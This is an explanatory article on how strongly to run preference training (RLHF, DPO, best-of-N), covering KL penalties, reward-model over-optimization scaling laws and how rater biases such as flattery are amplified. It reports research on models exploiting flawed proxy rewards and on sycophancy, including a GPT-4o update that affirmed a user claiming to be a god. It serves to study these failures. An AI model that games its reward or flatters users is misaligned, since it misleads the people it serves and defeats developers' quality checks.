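# Choosing post-training strength when preference data carries known biases

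## What does it mean to train a model harder on human preferences?

Preference training uses human judgments about competing answers to change how a language model responds. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them, and then asks people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, used roughly 10,000 worked examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning itself (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

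Training strength is how far preference training moves the model from its starting point toward answers that score highly. Developers control it with a few numerical settings, which matter because people's choices reflect random errors and systematic biases as well as good judgment.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

The raw material is a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a rater chose. To turn such records into a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

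P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the gap is 0, raters split evenly. If it is 1, 73% prefer A, and if it is 2, 88% do. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages.

The reward model estimates these scores for answers no rater has seen. It is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The developer trains it to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Later training maximizes the resulting score, called the proxy reward, in place of answer quality.

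Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting a reward model to preferences treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. They also show that when data are unlimited and the reward can take any form, the reward ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. Any feature that helps an answer win comparisons therefore raises its reward, whether or not it makes the answer better.

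### The penalty on drift

Training on the proxy reward alone would be risky, because the reward model is accurate only for answers fairly close to the ones it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this reason for a penalty on drift, and add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers. The usual objective is therefore to maximize

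average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and p₀(y) is the same probability under the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log[p(y)/p₀(y)] over answers that the trained model gives. Its unit is the nat, it equals zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave. The weight β is the KL coefficient, and a larger β means weaker training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to optimal control theory and its use in language models to work from 2019 onward. With β at zero, the objective makes no reference to the starting model at all.

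This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and require the probabilities to sum to one, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log[p(y)/p₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log p(y) leaves log p₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, so

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out this derivation, describes the result as the base model tilted exponentially by the reward. The factor 1/β is accordingly the tilt. The solution only reweights: an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

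When two answers are compared, the normalizing constant Z cancels, and the log-odds between them shift by their reward difference divided by β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives this formula. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and differ by 1 in reward, the log-odds in favor of the higher-reward answer become 1/β.

| KL coefficient β | Tilt 1/β | Odds for the better answer | Its probability | KL divergence (nats) |
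|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | 0.69 |

The 73% in the first row is also the share of raters who prefer the better answer when the gap is 1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training at β = 1 makes it give the better one about as often as raters would choose it. At β = 0.1, it gives that answer almost every time. Strong training thus turns a majority preference into near-certainty, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large once training optimizes against it.

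The KL divergence in the last column can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, because an answer that starts with a probability of one half can at most double in probability. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the tilt by ten but barely change the KL divergence.

### Why a value of β means nothing by itself

Multiplying every reward by a constant c changes the exponent to c·r(y)/β, which equals r(y)/(β/c), so it has the same effect as dividing β by c. For example, a run at β = 1 with rewards ten times larger matches the bottom row of the table. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, show this by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale, which leaves only the ratio of the penalty to that scale. Two teams that use the same β therefore train at different strengths if their reward scales differ.

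Papers also define β differently. Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in front of the KL divergence, so their β measures the tilt, and a β of 10 means a KL coefficient of 0.1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) follows the same convention, where β = 0 gives the reference model and an infinite β gives pure reward maximization. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) weights the reward by 1 − β and the KL divergence by β, which makes the ordinary KL coefficient β/(1 − β). A β of 0.5 therefore means a KL coefficient of 2 under the first convention, 1 under the second, and 0.5 in papers where β is the KL coefficient itself.

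### How training approaches the solution

Z sums over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Developers instead approach the solution through repeated small updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers, makes those that score higher than expected more likely, and clips each update so that no single step changes the model much. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

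Because GRPO divides the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation, multiplying every reward by c leaves its scores unchanged. The standard version adds the KL penalty separately, so β weights that penalty against rewards already rescaled for each prompt. When the answers to a prompt get nearly equal rewards, the division enlarges the small differences between them. The same β therefore corresponds to different strengths on different prompts.

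Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They turn the solution around to express the reward through the probabilities:

r(y) = β log[p(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z

Substituted into the Bradley-Terry model, the Z terms cancel, because only reward differences count. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from preference pairs:

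loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks opposite to their labels. In the two-answer example, if 73% of the labels favor the better answer, the average loss is lowest when the log-odds equal 1/β, which matches the table. If all the labels favor it, the loss keeps falling as the odds grow, so there is no finite optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* accordingly treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions.

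### The controls on training strength

The KL coefficient, β, is the most visible control. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the weaker the KL penalty, the higher the reward and the further the model moved from the original. Some teams adjust β during the run to keep the KL divergence near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common practice. These teams choose a KL budget, the largest divergence they will allow, instead of a fixed β. Lambert describes the KL penalty as still standard in most RLHF implementations in 2026, although many developers switch it off when they train reasoning on problems with checkable answers.

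The learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of optimization steps determine how close a run gets to the solution that β defines. To measure the gap, Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on two small tasks with 8 and 12 possible states and known rewards, so they could compare the model's choice probabilities with the formula. At a β of 0.375, the model moved only as far as the formula predicts for a β 3 to 3.5 times larger. When they varied β on the first task, training with the default learning rate and step count came close to the formula's solution at values of 1.5 and above. They attribute the shortfall at smaller values to the limited number of steps and samples. Their tasks are far simpler than open-ended conversation, but the experiment shows that training can be fairly mild even when β is low.

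A developer can also train harder without lowering β, by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. Each round then tilts a distribution that earlier rounds have already tilted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k rounds, each trained to its optimum, give the same result as a single round with β divided by k. In its experiments, these resets matched a lower β on proxy reward but achieved significantly higher true reward, so two runs with the same tilt can still differ in quality.

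Best-of-N works without any further training: the system samples N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. N is then the control on strength. Researchers usually convert it to a KL divergence with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives about 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. Drift grows slowly with N, since each further doubling adds at most about 0.7 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not, as earlier work had claimed, an equality. It is accurate when the model rarely produces the same answer twice among its N samples, which is plausible for long answers.

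The formula can be badly wrong for short responses, as Beirami and colleagues show with a case that has only two equally likely answers. The worse answer is chosen only if all N samples are that answer, which happens with probability 1/2ᴺ. Best-of-2 therefore gives the better answer 75% of the time and best-of-3 87.5%, close to the rows for β = 1 and β = 0.5. At N = 16, the true KL divergence is about 0.69 nats, far below the formula's 1.84.

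All these controls govern how much training changes the model. Whether those changes improve its answers depends on the proxy reward. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect.

### Noise and bias in the labels

Preference labels go wrong in two ways that call for different responses. One is label noise, which consists of random errors that favor no particular feature, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. If this happens on one label in ten, a 73% preference shows up in the data as about 68%, and the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry model recovers shrinks from 1 to 0.78, though the better answer still scores higher. In this simple case, noise acts like a somewhat larger β, and collecting more labels makes the estimated order more reliable.

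Rater bias is a systematic tendency to favor a feature, such as agreement with the user, more than its contribution to quality justifies. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce agreement by giving too much weight to support and confidence relative to accuracy, and cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o after which the model affirmed a user who claimed to be a god. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the raters' bias but does not reduce it.

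Majority voting among raters does not remove a bias they share. If two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and each rater chooses the flattering one 60% of the time, a majority vote of five independent raters will choose it 68% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce judgments to majority labels before fitting the reward. This suppresses random errors but strengthens a shared bias.

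Even without voting, the 60% preference for flattery becomes a reward gap of 0.41, and the tilt multiplies that gap just as it multiplies a gap in quality. If the model initially flattered half the time, training at β = 0.1 would make it flatter 98% of the time.

A team that has measured such a bias could train less hard, with a larger β, fewer steps or a smaller N. That would also give up some of the real improvement in the same labels, because the tilt acts on the whole reward. The team could instead keep the settings and use a bias-corrected objective, a loss or reward altered to cancel the known error, which relies on the estimate of the bias. The team has to decide whether to change the settings, the objective or both, and how accurate the estimate must be to justify either change.

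## When does further optimization make a model worse?

Finding the point at which over-optimization begins requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model instead of human raters. Later studies have largely copied their design.

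### A gold model in place of raters

The stand-in, or gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO. Because the gold model could easily score any number of answers, they could track both the proxy and gold rewards throughout optimization. They set the starting model's gold reward to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

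The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, flattened and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that they fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. A larger α means faster improvement at the start, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

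Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

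d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β exp(α/β − 1)

The table works through both formulas with illustrative constants.

| | Best-of-N (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
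| Gold reward at half that KL | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Gold reward at twice that KL | 1.04 | 1.66 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

Both curves are flat near the top. Stopping at half the KL divergence where the curve peaks loses 9% of the peak gain for best-of-N and 5% for reinforcement learning, while going to twice that divergence loses 17% and 8%. A team unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping somewhat early than by overshooting by the same factor.

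The peak is hard to predict, especially for reinforcement learning, where its location depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 41. Best-of-N is safer in practice because drift grows slowly with N. In the example, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples, while losing the entire gain would take roughly 200 billion.

A KL budget doesn't carry over between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same improvement, and the same amount of over-optimization. Best-of-N searches close to the starting model, while each PPO update builds on the previous ones, and some of the resulting changes add to the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods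 looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

The size of the language model had little effect on when further optimization began to lower its gold reward. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Why random error does not explain the decline

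An imperfect proxy need not make a model worse. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is s above average, the gold score is then above average by

s × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward adds 0.8 points of gold reward. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but further optimization never reduces it.

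The observed decline must therefore come from some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and would keep rewarding it even after optimization had made answers so long that extra length no longer helped. They had seen models trained this way give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

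### Does a KL penalty raise the peak?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the best quality a run could reach, even though it discourages the drift that makes a proxy unreliable. Their main experiments used no penalty, and they then repeated the training with penalties of several strengths. With a penalty, the model earned more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but the same gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping early. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

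Later evidence is mixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary proxy reward produced a much better model with a KL penalty than without one. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because a run without a penalty drifts further from its starting model in the same number of steps. A penalty can therefore improve the final model just by keeping it closer to the point where quality peaks.

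*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a less favorable result. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter model, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed that every run exploited the training judge to a similar degree. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests why a KL penalty might fail this way: the penalty confines the model to a smaller region, but the model still maximizes the same flawed reward there. On this argument, the penalty is a last-resort hedge that limits the damage without correcting the reward.

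### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would over-optimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers, while SLiC's loss stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs and seven KL coefficients. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

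For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and adding a length penalty did not remove the decline. With small KL coefficients, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-N formula, fit about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula. So the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve, and a fitted curve is a poor guide to win rates at divergences well beyond the data.

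Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. A likely reason is that the language model also serves as the reward model in these methods, so a smaller model gives a cruder proxy. Gao's smaller proxies also peaked earlier.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrain the model. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers and two labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of those two answers by the same factor. A model that splits its probability evenly between them satisfies this condition, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to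 the third answer, which no rater saw. In a toy problem with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

### How the KL budget should grow with the data

A team that collects more comparisons gets a better proxy and can presumably optimize harder against it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

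Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The budget puts one ceiling on the gain. A standard inequality gives, for every positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K).

The data put a second ceiling on it. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the best any method can do is to pick the top answer from about 2pM known ones. The largest of n normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log n), so the two ceilings together give

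gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this bound, so its rate cannot be improved in their model.

Because of the logarithm, extra data adds little. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the data ceiling is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37%. The KL budget should therefore grow like log M, or about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one adds drift without further gain from the labels.

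Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold scores. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. They then compared several formulas for how that peak depends on M.

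A second set of runs used noisy labels, each drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so close calls were the most likely to be mislabeled. This flipped 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each formula accounts for under best-of-N.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
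| 0.6 billion, 33.6% flipped | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, 33.6% flipped | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than anything faster. √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, though log M is slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Flipping a third of the labels left the shape of the curve much the same, which is encouraging for teams whose raters make only random errors. But the flips did not favor any feature, so the runs do not show how a systematic bias would affect the curve.

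The advice about the KL budget has weaker support than the fits suggest. The experiment measured the height of the peak for each M, but the rule K ≈ log M is about the peak's location, which comes from the theory alone. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats, well short of log 300,000, which is 12.6. Because p is also unknown in practice, the rule indicates how a budget should grow but not where it should start. Finally, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and training could use up the KL budget much faster.

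### Runs in which stronger training kept helping

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write short stories, and most of their evidence favors harder training. For the gold judge, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story in each pair was better. They then trained smaller judges on the gold judge's verdicts and used them to supervise online DPO, in which the current model writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the model trains on that choice.

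Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. These are Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The 765-point gap means that the gold judge would prefer the more strongly trained model's story about 82 times for every time it preferred the other's. A coefficient of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01, but the smallest, 0.002, gave the best result.

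These runs fit the hump-shaped curve if all of them were still on its rising side. A penalty of 0.1 was probably too strong for the short training run. In online DPO, the judge also labels the model's current answers, whereas the DPO runs that peaked early reused a fixed set of pairs. The sweep does not establish a safe KL budget, because Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed records of the divergence and warn against reading a threshold from them.

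Over-optimization did appear elsewhere in the same study. In one run with a KL coefficient of 0.02, the model's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end, a model trained with an untuned version of that judge had overtaken it, with a gold rating of 542. With judges of this type, larger models also peaked sooner, at around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model and around step 130 for the 8-billion one.

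The judge in that run was a "thinking" judge, which wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. "Answer-only" judges gave the verdict directly. Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but answer-only judges trained the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons. Across all eight, the models trained with answer-only judges peaked an average of 126 points higher. In a separate test, a thinking judge saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better model than the finished version did at 82.3%.

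Other studies have found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a weak predictor of how well a policy trained with it performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two, and policies trained with similarly accurate reward models performed quite differently. Rafailov and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

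*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies small gaps between rewards as one cause. In its experiment, the true reward's scores were squeezed closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model ranked every pair correctly but trained a worse model than less accurate reward models did. Smaller gaps between rewards act like a larger KL coefficient and also give the optimizer a weaker signal.

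The answer-only advantage is less certain. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, so it may have favored models trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best outputs, it chose the answer-only output in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

### Fresh labels in each round

If a reward model fails because training has moved the language model away from the answers the reward model learned from, an obvious remedy is to collect new preference labels on the language model's current answers. Iterated RLHF does this repeatedly, retraining the reward model and then the language model after each round of labeling.

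Gao's formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single round. With the constants from the earlier example and d = 4.5, a second round adds 1.24 to the gold reward, a third adds 0.73 and a fourth adds 0.52.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. The experiments used a 410-million-parameter language model, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that labeled answers to 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. In runs that restarted from the original model, it stayed positive even at high divergence by the fourth round. Gains leveled off after the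 third round, and some over-optimization remained in every variant.

The two most important choices were to pool the labels from all rounds, which worked better than using only the newest ones, and to restart each round from the original fine-tuned model. Restarting was more reliable than continuing from the latest model because a badly over-optimized model was hard to recover. Averaging such a model's weights with those of its starting point helped in many runs but did not fix the worst ones.

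The collapse at 200 nats also shows why the rule K ≈ log M can't be used directly to set a KL limit for PPO. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, yet Wolf and colleagues still saw useful gold rewards at 50 nats and above. This is consistent with Gao's finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-N.

### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that a model can also exploit its proxy while hardly moving from its starting point, if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

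Their construction picks a large threshold t and gives answers whose error exceeds t a total probability of c/t, where c is a constant. Because each of these answers earns more than t, together they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / q(t)]

where q(t) is the probability of such answers under the reference model. With heavy tails, log[1/q(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t rises.

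For example, let q(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the model gives an extreme answer 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it gives one 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.002 nats. In both cases the average proxy reward rises by about 15, while nearly all answers stay the same and true quality hardly changes. If the tail were exponential instead, with q(t) = exp(−t), the same strategy would produce a divergence close to 10 nats however large t became.

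A KL budget therefore can't rule out this kind of failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed budget on a related measure, the Rényi divergence, does prevent unlimited reward inflation under certain conditions on the tails. Capping the reward also works, although it can distort a task in which very large rewards are real.

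The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have this problem. Scores from two open models looked light-tailed on most tests, and a search for high-scoring nonsense found little to exploit. Using the best such text 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible text, and future reward models could behave differently.

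They also proved that lowering the KL coefficient toward zero raises true quality without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Since Gao's gold reward fell, at least one of these conditions must have failed, and they think it was probably independence.

Strong optimization can fail to improve quality even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on middling ones. Selecting for an extremely high score then picks out middling answers whose errors raised their scores, and average quality ends up where it started.

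### What a gold model cannot detect

In all of these experiments except the summarization study, the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the result, so the curves show how far a trained model has departed from its raters' judgment. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because labels can differ from what people really want. For instance, a rater may pick an answer that only appears to do what was asked. The experiments don't measure the over-optimization that results from such differences.

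Suppose raters reward flattery as well as quality. A gold model trained on their choices will do the same, so its score will be quality plus a bonus for flattery. A perfect proxy would give the same score. The gap between proxy and gold would be zero, and the gold reward would never start to fall, even if the model became less accurate as it became more flattering.

If the gold reward is an imperfect proxy for true quality, it can keep rising after true quality has started to fall. In the earlier best-of-N example, the gold reward was R = d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks at d = 2.5. If 0.3d of that reward comes from the flattery bonus, true quality is d(0.7 − 0.2d), which peaks at d = 1.75.

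| KL divergence | Gold reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | 1.14 | 0.61 (its peak) |
| 6.25 nats | 1.25 (its peak) | 0.50 |
| 12.25 nats | 1.05 | 0 |

Quality peaks at less than half the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks, so a team that stopped at the gold peak would believe it had avoided over-optimization when quality had already started to fall. By 12.25 nats, the model is no better than when it started, yet the gold reward is still at 84% of its maximum.

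The story-writing study gives a real example of a flaw that a gold judge can miss. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated answer-only model opened with the same line. Someone reading many of them would notice at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time has no reason to mark either down.

A judge that did not supply the labels is more likely to expose the raters' bias. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries from models trained on human preferences. This would help only with biases GPT-4 does not share. A judge that also favors long or agreeable answers would produce the same misleading curve.

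## Do the KL coefficient, learning rate and step count do the same job?

In real training runs, the KL coefficient, the learning rate and the number of steps are not interchangeable, because they have different side effects. In an idealized run, all three control the tilt, so a team that wanted gentler training could adjust whichever was most convenient.

### The ideal case

Mirror descent is an idealized training method that adjusts the probability of every possible answer separately. Each step multiplies the probability of answer y by exp(η r(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Starting from the reference model with no KL penalty, the first two steps give

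p₁(y) = p₀(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z₁

p₂(y) = p₁(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z₂ = p₀(y) × exp(2η r(y)) / (Z₁Z₂)

Each further step adds another η r(y) to the exponent, so after n steps

pₙ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(ηn r(y)) / Z

The KL-penalized objective has the solution p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The two are identical when

β = 1/(ηn)

For example, 500 steps of size 0.01 give ηn = 5, which produces exactly the same model as training to convergence with a penalty of β = 0.2. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 1 in reward, the higher-reward answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. A hundred steps of size 0.05 would have the same effect.

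Most runs have both a penalty and a limited number of steps. The penalty lowers the reward of each answer by β log[p(y)/p₀(y)], using the current model's probabilities. If the tilt so far is a, this quantity equals βa r(y) plus a constant, so the next step adds only η(1 − βa) to the tilt. Movement slows as the tilt approaches 1/β, and after n steps

tilt = [1 − (1 − ηβ)ⁿ] / β

The table applies this formula with η = 0.01.

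| KL coefficient β | Tilt after 500 steps | Tilt after 5,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 5.0 | 50 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 18.4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

At β = 0.05, the first 500 steps raise the tilt to 4.4. Removing the penalty would raise it only to 5.0, but doubling the number of steps would raise it to 7.9. At β = 1, the model has already reached its limit after 500 steps, so more steps change nothing. In Song and Zhu's small tasks, training also fell well short of the formula's solution only when β was low.

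Every model along this path is a tilted version of the reference model, with or without the penalty. So in the ideal case, early stopping can produce any model that a penalty can, which fits Gao's finding that the two had the same effect on quality.

### Why real runs leave this path

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update that makes one chat answer more likely can also change how the model solves equations.

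Ordinary gradient training also favors answers that are already common. Suppose a model stores one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities. A plain gradient step changes the score of answer y by

η × p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Gradient training scales the update for each answer by its probability p(y), which mirror descent does not do, so an answer with a probability of 1% gets a hundredth of the update it would get under mirror descent. Two runs can reach the same average reward with quite different distributions of answers.

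Most developers use an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the tilt grow ten times faster under mirror descent. With Adam, it barely changes the step size, but it still moves the end point set by the KL penalty. Reward scale therefore matters much more for choosing β than for choosing the learning rate.

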